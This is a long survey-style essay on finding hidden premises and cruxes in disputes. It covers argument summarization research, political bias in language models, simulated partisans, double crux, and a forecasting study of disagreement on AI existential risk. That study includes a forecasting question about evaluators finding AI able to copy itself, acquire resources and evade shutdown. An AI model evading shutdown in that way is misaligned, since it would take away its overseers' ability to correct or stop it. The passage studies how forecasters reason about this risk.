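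The program made both kinds of matching error. It gave a high score to a false match between an argument that sufficiently strong women should be allowed to fight and the key point that any woman who wants a combat role should be free to take one. The original sentences share much of their wording, but the condition is strength in the first and choice in the second. The program also gave a low score to a real match. The argument was that journalism is essential to democracy, so the state shouldn't subsidize it, and the key point was that government intervention can introduce bias. The argument never mentions bias, so a reader has to supply the link. Missing such matches is the more worrying error for hidden premises, because we are looking for what is implied.

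*Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extracted the key points automatically, with results comparable to a human expert's. It also applied the method to municipal surveys and user reviews. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews systems from 2023 and 2024 that first group the arguments, then either write a key point for each group or pick its most representative argument.

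Current models may group arguments better than the reference answers used to score them, so a low score may not mean that a model grouped them badly. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, had people check the groups in the standard benchmark, a 2021 extension of the original data. The checkers thought that only 68% of the arguments under a key point expressed its reasoning, compared with 86% for groups made by Alibaba's Qwen3-235B without special training. Nearly half of the benchmark's key points repeated others. Of the arguments that the benchmark listed as matching no key point, the checkers confirmed only about a third. These figures are rough because the check covered three topics, with one person per topic for the grouping.

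Shi and Cocarascu also drew several samples of 30 to 50 arguments from each topic, and different samples produced different key points. On whether governments should regulate social media, one sample emphasized platforms' influence on society and their accountability, while another emphasized crime prevention and data protection. So a premise may be missing from one camp's list only because of which arguments were collected.

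All of this work sorts arguments by both topic and stance and matches them only within the same side, so it doesn't compare the camps. It also deals with stated reasons rather than the premises behind them. In the homeschooling example, supporters of a ban argued that parents aren't qualified to teach, and opponents argued that the home is a good learning environment. Both arguments seem to assume that the policy should depend on how well children learn, but neither list contains that assumption. Someone could recover such premises first, pool them without stance labels, and look for groups that include premises from both camps. The argument about parents' right to choose would probably stay outside the group that shares this assumption, since it doesn't depend on how well children learn.

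### Reasons that come from the model

A quicker method is to have a model argue as a member of each camp instead of using real arguments. The drawback is that the same model writes both lists of premises.

*LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) analyses 156,240 responses from six open models to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online political quiz. The researchers collected these responses by varying the instructions and assigning the models personas, such as "far left" or "far right". In some prompts the model had to choose an answer, and in others it could write freely. The researchers split the free answers into sentences, grouped similar sentences and kept the groups that gave a reason. This produced 584 recurring reasons, which they called tropes.

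The personas could change the models' stances a lot, but many justifications stayed the same. On questions about social values, 32 tropes appeared under far-left, mainstream and far-right personas alike, including the claim that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances.

The overlap is between personas that gave the same reason for the same stance, so this result doesn't show 32 premises shared by both sides. For each proposition, Wright and colleagues grouped the supporting answers separately from the opposing ones because they thought one reason was unlikely to serve both. A premise that supports both sides of one proposition, like incompatibilism in the free-will dispute, therefore couldn't have shown up as shared.

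The repetition may also come from phrases the models tend to produce. Llama 3 and Zephyr, which come from different developers, both produced the claim that we must work towards a more equitable society with opportunities for everyone "regardless of their background". Models with similar architectures or training data had more tropes in common, which is consistent with the tropes reflecting how developers built the models. If a model tends to mention equal opportunity whatever persona it is given, then finding equal opportunity in both camps' lists is weak evidence about either camp. A useful control would be to ask the model the same question with no persona and discount any premise that also appears in that answer.

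Models also have default stances that could affect which premises they supply. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) asked nine models neutral questions about 107 contentious issues. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time before seeing any arguments. On 21 issues, every model that took the full test was this consistent. The usual answer on school uniforms varied a lot between models, so two analysts using different models might start from different defaults.

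### Judging both sides' arguments alike

To find an argument's hidden premises, a model must judge whether the conclusion already follows from the stated ones. If it accepts arguments for one party more readily, it will overlook gaps in them and find more gaps in the other party's arguments. The lists of hidden premises for the two parties would then differ because of the model's bias.

Gubelmann and Karray (2025), in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, tested language models for political bias with mirrored arguments. One argument concludes that Nikki Haley is a superior politician to Kamala Harris, because Haley is a Republican, Harris is a Democrat, and every Republican is a superior politician to every Democrat. The argument is valid, although its last premise is absurd. Swapping the parties and the names gives an equally valid argument for the other side.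 Replacing "superior" with "taller" in the premise makes either version invalid. Other arguments gave ordinary, less conclusive reasons, such as a party's competence on the issues that matter most to the speaker.

The researchers also moved the conclusion, reordered the premises or inserted the irrelevant sentence "the sun rises every day". They gave the models zero, eight or 32 solved examples. Half of the 6,432 prompts were in English and half were in German, about Swiss politics. They tested 16 configurations of models from 2024, including the same models at different levels of numerical precision.

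On the English prompts, average accuracy was 68% with no solved examples and 77% with 32, compared with about 50% for guessing. Across both languages, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 90% right with 32 examples, and no other configuration exceeded 82%. The irrelevant sentence greatly reduced accuracy. With no solved examples, the models recognized only about 20% of the valid arguments that contained it, although adding a true but irrelevant premise can't make this kind of deductive argument invalid.

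Gubelmann and Karray measured bias by counting the invalid arguments a model accepted for each side and subtracting the number of valid ones it rejected. They then subtracted the left's total from the right's and divided by the number of arguments per side. For example, a model that wrongly accepts 100 right-leaning arguments and wrongly rejects 30 has a total of 70 for the right. If it also wrongly accepts 150 left-leaning arguments and wrongly rejects 45, its total for the left is 105. With 1,000 arguments per side, its score is (70 − 105) / 1,000 = −3.5%, which indicates a lean to the left.

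In English, the average score was −6% with no examples, −3% with eight and −4% with 32. The lean was statistically significant for 11 of the 16 configurations, but GPT-4o's scores were between −2% and 1%. In German, the averages went from −3% to 1%, with no clear lean. For comparison, the researchers replaced the politicians with chess and poker players. The models' bias towards chess started at 7% and almost vanished with 32 examples, whereas the political bias in English persisted.

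The bias was widespread but small, and general unreliability was the larger problem. The accuracy figures come from models that are now old. Current ones would probably do much better on such schematic arguments, but it is less clear that the political lean has gone. Anyone using a model to compare two camps can easily repeat the mirror test by swapping the parties in the actual arguments and checking whether the recovered premises swap too.

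### What each camp thinks the other believes

Even if two lists of premises match perfectly, someone still has to work out whether each camp holds those premises, and people often misjudge what their opponents believe. Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, found that Democrats and Republicans overestimate how many of their opponents approve of things like embezzlement and child pornography. On average, people guessed about 23%, while the true figure was under 5% for both parties, according to the researchers' account in Scientific American. Almost everyone shares the premise that these things are wrong, but many people think a large minority of the other side rejects it.

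People also misjudge the other party's views on democracy. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Misperceptions between political parties could erode democracy* describes a study in which members of both parties overwhelmingly valued free and fair elections but severely underestimated how much the other party valued them. In a 2024 survey reported in The Bulwark's *Is the Other Party “the Enemy”?*, Democrats guessed that 47% of Republicans would agree that violence against Democrats was now justified, but the actual figure was 13%. The most ideological people may be the worst informants, since *Through the Ideology of the Beholder* found that the most liberal Democrats and the most conservative Republicans were the most likely to misperceive the other party's beliefs.

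These percentages don't measure how well people understand their opponents in general. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* argues that researchers choose questions they find interesting, probably ones where they expect large errors. Nobody can draw a random sample of all possible questions. In an ideological Turing test, a person tries to state the other side's views well enough to pass for a member of it, and the essay reports that people in both parties can do this.

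That test is closer to our problem, because it can cover reasons as well as opinions. In *The ideological turing test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) used it to measure how accurately 1,200 people in Britain represented their opponents' arguments. The topics were vaccines, Brexit and veganism (Stafford, 2026, slides). People who passed were more likely to believe that their opponents had good reasons, but they didn't report having researched or discussed the topic more. Knowing a lot about a dispute apparently doesn't guarantee that someone can state the other side's case.

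Language models learn from text in which camps describe each other, so they could pick up these mistakes. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants* that online text rarely identifies its author's social group, and when it does mention a group, the author may well be an outsider. A model that associates "a blind person" with such text may learn what sighted people think blind people are like.

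The study compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. The people wrote either as themselves or as they imagined a member of another group would. In many cases the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers, especially for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect varied by group and question, and the study didn't test political parties. Partisans often announce their party when they write, so outsiders' descriptions of them may dominate less.

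### Simulated members of a camp

A model can also portray a camp as more uniform than it is. Wang and colleagues point out that training rewards a model for predicting likely text. A group's most likely answer leaves out its minorities. This matters for shared premises because the people in one camp who accept the other camp's assumption are often a minority.

Newer models still have this problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked for their answers. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. The more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one. In a second survey, covering 63 countries, the models produced differences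 between groups that don't exist among real people in up to 41% of cases. A simulated dispute could therefore hide a premise that the real camps share.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (November 2026) found the same pattern. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. The spread of opinion within a party was roughly 60% of the human level for a Gemma model and under half for a GPT model on one dataset. Answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also too strongly correlated. Telling the model to be more diverse didn't fix the problem. A model with this tendency may attribute a premise to a camp just because it fits the camp's other views.

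More detailed personas don't reliably help either. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), simulated partisans with full personas gave every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other. Removing political details from the personas reduced this, but made some gaps between the parties smaller than in real data. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that giving models more of a real user's past posts made the imitation more coherent but more of a caricature.

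The errors seem worst in how each camp views the other. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared how simulated and real people changed their views after reading a briefing. On questions about the other party, the simulated partisans moved in the wrong direction 80% of the time, compared with 26% on policy questions.

Even so, a flawed simulation may be better than an opponent's guess. In a survey of 500 partisans, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for environmentally friendly shopping by about one and a half standard deviations, while Republicans' error about Democrats was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A chatbot representing Republicans was much more accurate than Democrats were. But *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that models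 exaggerated the parties' positions more than people did. The studies used different models and questions, and it is easier for a model to be more accurate than people on a question they get badly wrong.

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking a model directly how a group's answers are distributed generally worked better than simulating the group's members one at a time. Models usually make groups look more uniform than they are, but with this method they made them look less uniform. The predictions were most accurate for moderates and got worse towards both ends of the spectrum, where the camps in a polarized dispute are. Still, "what share of this camp would accept this premise?" is probably a better prompt than "you are a member of this camp; do you accept it?"

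Nearly all of these studies compare opinions on fixed-choice questions, and there is much less evidence about the reasons behind those opinions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared free-text answers about how drone operators should handle people's data. The question isn't partisan, but the results are suggestive. The model-written answers mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one in the human answers, yet the models' answers were more alike. People asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often as the models did. If simulated partisans also give four reasons where real ones give one, the two camps' lists will overlap more often by chance.

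So simulation can mislead by exaggerating the distance between the camps' opinions and by giving both camps the same stock reasons. Having the model produce several claims before it answers may partly help, since this gave more varied answers in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025). Someone would still have to check the claims for accuracy by comparing them with what people in the camp write. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues for using open-ended answers in simulations because they reveal justifications and framings that fixed choices conceal. But comparing simulated answers with real ones isn't enough to find hidden premises, because real people leave these premises out too, so someone has to ask them directly.

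## Double crux: how people search for the point a dispute turns on

Double crux is one procedure for asking people directly. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, developed it, and Duncan Sabien described it in *Double Crux*, written for the Center's handbook. To check that they have found a double crux, two people have to explain how it bears on their original disagreement, and that connection is often a premise neither had stated.

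### The procedure

The handbook gives five steps. The two parents who disagree about school uniforms can go through them.

They start by finding a disagreement. It can be a direct contradiction or just a difference in confidence, as when one person is 60% sure of something and the other is 90% sure.

Next they make the disagreement concrete. Sabien advises people to define their terms, pick a specific test case and argue about actions where they can. "Schools should require uniforms" might become "our middle school should require uniforms from next September", and "bullying" might become whatever pupils report in an anonymous survey. Some disputes end here because the parties meant different things by the same words. Sabien retells a story about CIA analysts in the 1950s who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, though the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20%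 to 80%.

Then each parent looks for cruxes. They can make separate lists and compare them, or work together, each saying what would change their mind. Suppose one parent lists bullying and the price of clothes, and the other lists bullying and the children's wish to dress as they like. Bullying is on both lists and the parents disagree about it, so it is a candidate for a double crux.

In the fourth step, which the handbook calls "resonate", each parent imagines the question about bullying settled, first one way and then the other, and watches for hesitation. If the parent in favour pictures a good study that found no effect and immediately thinks "but they'd still be cheaper", then bullying isn't a crux for that parent.

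The last step is to repeat the process on the new statement. Perhaps one parent thinks that children pick on each other over clothes, while the other thinks they would pick on each other over phones instead. Ideally the process ends in a fact someone can look up or an experiment someone can run.

In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else at the Center, reduces the search to four questions for a facilitator. In Tyre's deliberately silly example, Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea and Alex thinks more people should. The facilitator asks whether Barbra's reason is that tea causes cancer, and whether Barbra would be fine with tea if it didn't. The facilitator then asks Alex whether tea causes cancer, and whether Alex would turn against tea if it did. The convenient answers are yes, yes, no and yes. Tyre warns that in a real conversation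 at least one answer will quite likely be the opposite, and that each question may take fifteen minutes.

### A disputed fact and an agreed premise

Each parent's argument used only one half of the "if and only if", so a reader of the two arguments can't tell whether either parent accepts the other half. The facilitator tests this with the second and fourth questions, which ask the parent in favour what they would think if uniforms did *not* reduce bullying, and the parent against what they would think if uniforms did.

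If both parents give the convenient answer, they still disagree about whether uniforms reduce bullying, but they agree that schools should have uniforms if and only if uniforms reduce bullying. The statement they agree on is a shared hidden premise. Sabien defines success as agreement on such if-then statements, so the parents can succeed while still disagreeing about uniforms.

Ramsey's maxim brings out a weakness in this standard. Suppose a hard determinist and a libertarian use double crux on whether anyone is ever morally responsible. They would probably settle on determinism as the disputed fact and write down "if determinism is true, nobody is responsible" as common ground. By Sabien's standard they have done well. But a compatibilist would say that they have just agreed on the mistake that keeps their dispute going, and their next step is to investigate determinism. The "resonate"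 step might catch a premise that one of them secretly doubts, but not one that both find obvious. Someone looking for shared errors should therefore question the agreed if-then statement before moving on to the facts.

### Where it breaks down

Many conclusions don't rest on any single belief. A parent might favour uniforms because they seem to reduce bullying a little, save a little money, make mornings slightly easier and help children concentrate. This parent could truthfully say of each reason that dropping it wouldn't change their mind. The facilitator would then find no crux, even though enough evidence would change the parent's view.

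The obvious fix is to combine the reasons into one crux, and Sabien does something like this with a person who supports dress codes for two reasons and might stop supporting them if *neither* reason held. But the more reasons the crux combines, the closer it gets to "uniforms do more good than harm", which is the original dispute. One of Tyre's students had this problem in a conversation about whether advertising is bad on balance, where the pair's crux turned out to be how bad the bad parts of advertising are. The student thought it would have helped to collect several cruxes and pick the most substantive. Tyre wasn't sure what would have helped most, but the case led Tyre to add advice about first reducing a person's rambling explanation to one simple statement that the person enthusiastically accepts.

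Another reader of Tyre's essay distinguished a reason that originally convinced somebody from one they picked up later because they already held the view. Either might pass as a crux, but disproving them has different effects. A parent who has always liked uniforms, and read about bullying afterwards, may sincerely say that a negative study would change their mind, then read the study and feel no different. The answer to a crux question is a prediction about oneself, and it can be wrong. Sabien allows for this and counts it as progress, since the parent has learned something. But it is a problem for an analyst who has already recorded the if-then statement as a premise that the parent holds.

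A clash of values can look like a refusal to answer. In a conversation about the Black Lives Matter protests, Tyre asked a friend a crux question, roughly whether it would matter if the movement's leaders were wrong about what their actions would achieve. The friend twice sidestepped it. When they stopped to work out why, they found that the friend saw the protests partly as an expression of pain, and thought it wrong to tell people to keep that to themselves whatever the protests achieved. Tyre had been thinking of the protests only as a strategy for social change. The failed question thus revealed a hidden premise that the two didn't share, that the protests should be judged by their results. Tyre admits that this was an easy case, because the friend trusted Tyre and had practised this kind of introspection.

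Other people won't entertain the hypothetical at all. One critic wrote to Tyre that people asked what they would think if vaccines caused autism will reply that they don't, while believers asked the opposite will reply that they do. Tyre largely accepted this. Some people may never learn to consider such a hypothetical, and nearly everyone loses the ability as a conversation heats up. In public, saying "that would change my mind" can also sound to a casual listener like conceding the point. Tyre's remedies are practice, real curiosity about the other person, and offering one's own cruxes first. These seem plausible for two people talking in private, but they help much less in a televised debate.

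Finally, the other person may only want to win. Sabien notes that such a person has an incentive to bury the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that the opponent wastes time on the other ten. Sabien still recommends assuming good faith unless there is clear evidence against it, and compares this to guessing the colors of marbles drawn from a bag that is 70% black and 30% white. Someone who always guesses black will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses white three times in ten, to match the bag, will be right only 58% of the time. But all errors are equally bad in this analogy, whereas revealing what would change your mind to someone who means to exploit it may do far more harm than being a bit guarded with an honest person. The analogy also depends on most people arguing in good faith, which is what people in a polarized dispute doubt about the other side.

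A reader raised with Tyre the general complaint that double crux is easiest where it is least needed. Tyre broadly agreed, and prefers to set aside at least four hours for a real dispute. Most of that time is spent dealing with defensiveness and translating one person's way of thinking into the other's. Tyre also pointed out that one person can do much of the work alone, by paraphrasing and by saying what would change their own mind, though the full four-question pattern needs both people.

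### How much evidence there is

Sabien calls the method preliminary and acknowledges that it "has yet to receive formal study". There still seems to be no experiment comparing pairs who use double crux with pairs who just talk for the same length of time. Without one, it is hard to tell whether any benefit comes from the method or from two patient people deciding to listen to each other. According to *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, the technique hasn't spread beyond circles close to the Center, and people who meet to practise it often struggle to find anything to disagree about.

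There is better evidence about adversarial collaboration, a relative of double crux in which researchers or forecasters who disagree work together and try to agree in advance on what evidence would move each side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which is arguably more useful than changing sides. These are self-reports, though, and nobody measured the scholars' beliefs before and after the collaborations.

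### Twenty-two people and the risk from AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-measured search for cruxes, and is about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which four months of discussion hardly changed the views of either specialists or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments, and the 2024 study set out to test that.

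They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned about AI, mostly on the advice of staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. They defined "existential catastrophe" as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read, argued online and met in pairs, one from each side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

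Neither group's forecasts changed much. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even the concerned group's drop had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end, the sceptics and the concerned group each listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the other's case closely matched the other's own version. A few participants still felt misunderstood, and the researchers judged the match themselves, but participants could evidently state the case they rejected.

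The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by the end of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk would be if it happened. The researchers calculated what each participant's risk estimate would be if the event didn't happen. They scored each question by its value of information, meaning how much a participant should expect the answer to change their estimate, and by how much the answer would narrow or widen the gap between two people's estimates.

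The table gives median answers to some of the more revealing questions, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second. Each figure is a separate median, so a row may combine answers from different people.

| Event | Chance of it | Risk estimate if it happens | Risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
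| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates by 2030 | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more in 2030 | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| The world economy grows by over 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% | 19.8% / 0.1% |

The first question was the best at bringing people together. It was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, and the runner-up was the strongest for seven. The evaluators it referred to were METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group.

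Even so, it wouldn't bring them much closer. In the researchers' example pair, Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators find these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a single probability of about 22% and calculated that the answer would close 5.35% of the gap on average, leaving 21.48 points. That percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. A plain average of the two possible gaps gives about 21.7, so the expected reduction is roughly one point by either method.

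The expected narrowing comes entirely from Yael and Blake's disagreement about what the evaluators will find. Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by Yael's probabilities, average 22.9%, which is where Yael started. This must be true of anyone with consistent probabilities, because a person who expected to be less worried later should be less worried now. But Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does, and so expects Yael to end up at about 21%. This disagreement fits the requirement that a double crux be disputed. But Blake's estimate hardly changes whatever the evaluators find, so for this pair the best crux is a crux only for Yael.

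The median sceptic would react more strongly, with a tenfold increase from 0.1% to 1%, but thinks the finding very unlikely. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can consistently expect at most a one in ten chance of ending up at 1% or higher. If the chance were greater, the starting estimate should have been above 0.1%.

### Disputed facts without an agreed premise

Some questions would push the groups further apart. If three of the five safety researchers halved their estimates, most of the concerned group would be greatly relieved, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their view at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently and hadn't been convincing so far. The sceptics also thought such a change unlikely, so the concerned were expected to grow more worried while the sceptics kept the same view. For the median pair on this question, the gap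 would widen by about 10%.

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether the experts it already trusted would change their minds. The groups disagreed about how likely this was, so they had a disputed fact, but they shared no premise about whose opinion should count.

The question about economic growth failed as a crux too, which is more surprising because every concerned participant thought such growth more likely than any sceptic did. The participants disagreed about how it would affect the risk. Ten said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference, and both camps were split. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought AI that useful would soon be dangerous. If the parents had been in this position, they would have measured bullying and then argued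 about whether less of it was a reason for or against uniforms.

Several popular topics scored even lower. For the median member of either group, two questions had no value of information: whether American growth would average 4% until 2030, and whether the government would require tests before AI systems are deployed. Participants made these forecasts in about ten minutes each, and some complained about the wording, so better questions on the same topics might have scored higher.

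The evaluators' question came closest to an if-then statement that both groups accepted. A positive finding would make nearly all the sceptics more worried, but some of the concerned group would be less worried, because it would mean that somebody was running good tests and had caught the problem in time.

### What the disagreement rests on

The two groups agreed that powerful AI is probably coming, which outsiders might take to be the main point of dispute. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' low estimates of risk therefore don't come from doubting that powerful AI will arrive. But this agreement isn't a shared hidden premise in the full sense, because the sceptics' case for low risk doesn't need it.

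The two groups also came much closer when asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

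Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining gap to four expectations: how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will still be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The answers to most of the 2030 questions are only weak evidence about these expectations. The researchers also didn't ask how people would react if several alarming things happened together, which might change their views much more than any one event.

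In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have any single question that would bring them together, because if they had one they would already disagree less. As a point of logic, this is too strong. Two people can agree on what a claim would imply and still be far apart because they disagree about whether the claim is true, and the full report includes a made-up example of this. The suggestion is more persuasive as a guess about people who have argued for months and have already worked through the easy cruxes.

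Beneath the four expectations, the researchers found differences that have little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments as a guide to the future and wanted real demonstrations to confirm them. That last difference is about what counts as evidence, so it would probably come up again whichever fact the two groups chose to investigate.

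## How well language models find cruxes

The collaboration on AI risk took twenty-two people eight weeks, whereas a language model can list possible cruxes for any dispute in seconds. The list is only useful if the dispute depends on those cruxes. To check this, researchers need a record of where people's or models' answers differed, or of what changed those answers. They have used differences among a model's own forecasts, price movements on a betting market, and exam questions with known answers.

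### Predicting where forecasts will differ

A model that forecasts the same event several times reasons a little differently each time. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict where those differences will occur. It defines a crux as a question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed their conclusions.

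One of their examples is whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. By this definition, a rival airline's bankruptcy is a crux if the forecasts give it different weight, but Frontier's cash is not a crux if every forecast assumes the airline has enough, however much cash matters to the airline.

The researchers used 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. For each game, a model wrote nine forecasts from a fixed set of scouting reports. Each Metaculus event got about thirty forecasts, each based on its own web searches.

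To find the cruxes, a model compared the nine forecasts two at a time, for a total of 36 pairs. For each pair, it listed the factual questions on which the two forecasts took opposite sides. It did this even when both predicted the same winner, because their reasons might conflict. For example, one forecast might predict that a team will win because it will rarely lose the ball, while another might predict that the same team will lose the ball often but win on rebounds.

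Separately, a model named cruxes in advance. For the games, it read all the scouting reports but none of the forecasts. For Metaculus, it read only the question text.

The researchers then drew 25 cruxes at random from each list and pooled them. A small model scored every pair on whether settling one crux would settle the other, and a clustering program used the scores to group the cruxes. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists.

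The raw overlap between the two lists is hard to interpret, because many cruxes match no other crux, even in their own list, and a group of one can't contain both kinds. So the researchers calculated a baseline by keeping the groups fixed and shuffling the labels "named in advance" and "found by comparison" among the 50 cruxes. After a shuffle, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing both kinds, and a group of three has a 77% chance. The average of these chances over all the groups is the overlap to expect if the two lists were random samples from the same pool.

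The overlap for cruxes named in advance was well below the baseline. It was 13.4% for the basketball games, compared with a baseline of 39.2%, and 39.9% for the Metaculus events, compared with 70.9%. The overlap was below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events.

Reber and colleagues describe this as doing worse than a random shuffle, which is accurate but easy to misread as doing worse than random guesses at the cruxes. Any consistent difference between the lists pushes the overlap below the baseline, since each list then tends to form its own groups. The result shows that the questions in the two lists are about different things, not that the cruxes named in advance are bad questions.

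Some of the model's questions look rather good. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, it asked whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed over details such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Someone deciding which team to back might prefer the question about free throws. Some of the differences may also come from the set-up, because each forecast used only one of the three reports on each team, and a fact in one report could be missing from another.

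Vague wording explains part of the gap. Asking for more specific cruxes raised the share that stated a particular value from 32% to 97%. It also narrowed the gap between overlap and baseline in the games from about 25 points to 16, but only because the baseline fell, while the overlap stayed at about 17%. Models predicted the cruxes of their own forecasts only about a point better than those of another model's forecasts.

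Reading one finished forecast worked better than predicting. Cruxes extracted from a single forecast had an overlap of 18.8% in the basketball games, against a baseline of 25.1%, and were at about the baseline on Metaculus. The basketball baseline is lower mainly because a single forecast yields only about 12 cruxes, rather than 25. But a single basketball forecast covered only 28.6% of the cruxes found by comparison, while a random sample of the same size would have covered 37.8%. This suggests collecting the arguments in a dispute before looking for cruxes in them. Comparing every pair is also cheap, at an estimated six to eight cents per game.

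Most of the models were small. In the main basketball test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano wrote the forecasts, named the cruxes in advance and compared the forecasts. On Metaculus, the much larger GPT-5.4 named the cruxes, but it had to anticipate forecasts by GPT-5 nano without seeing the web pages those forecasts relied on. It could hardly have guessed, for instance, that some forecasts about Frontier would cite a particular bankruptcy-risk score. Three models with publicly available weights also scored below their baselines on the basketball games. The best current models might do better, especially if they saw the same information as the forecaster.

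A bigger problem is that nobody checked whether these cruxes would have changed a forecast. In 30 of the 59 games, all nine forecasts picked the same winner. The method shows that two forecasts disagree about a fact, but it relies on the model comparing them to judge whether the answer could have changed the conclusion, which is the second half of the definition of a crux. Every crux also counts equally, so missing a decisive one is penalized no more than missing a trivial one.

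The matching is uncertain too. The researchers checked it against 2,000 pairs that another language model had judged. That model found only 34 matches, and only three of those were between a crux named in advance and one found by comparison. The overlap depends on matches of that kind, and three are too few to tell us much about how reliably the program finds them.

### Value of information

Forecasters can disagree about a question that isn't worth answering. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the answers to models' questions changed people's beliefs. It used Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

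Their measure is the value of information, defined as the expected reduction in uncertainty from learning the answer to a crux. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If an event has probability *p*, its entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, as with a fair coin, and 0 when the outcome is certain. Let *q* be the probability that the answer to the crux is yes, and let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the probabilities of the event after a yes and after a no. Then

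value of information = *H*(*p*) − [*q* *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) *H*(*p*₀)].

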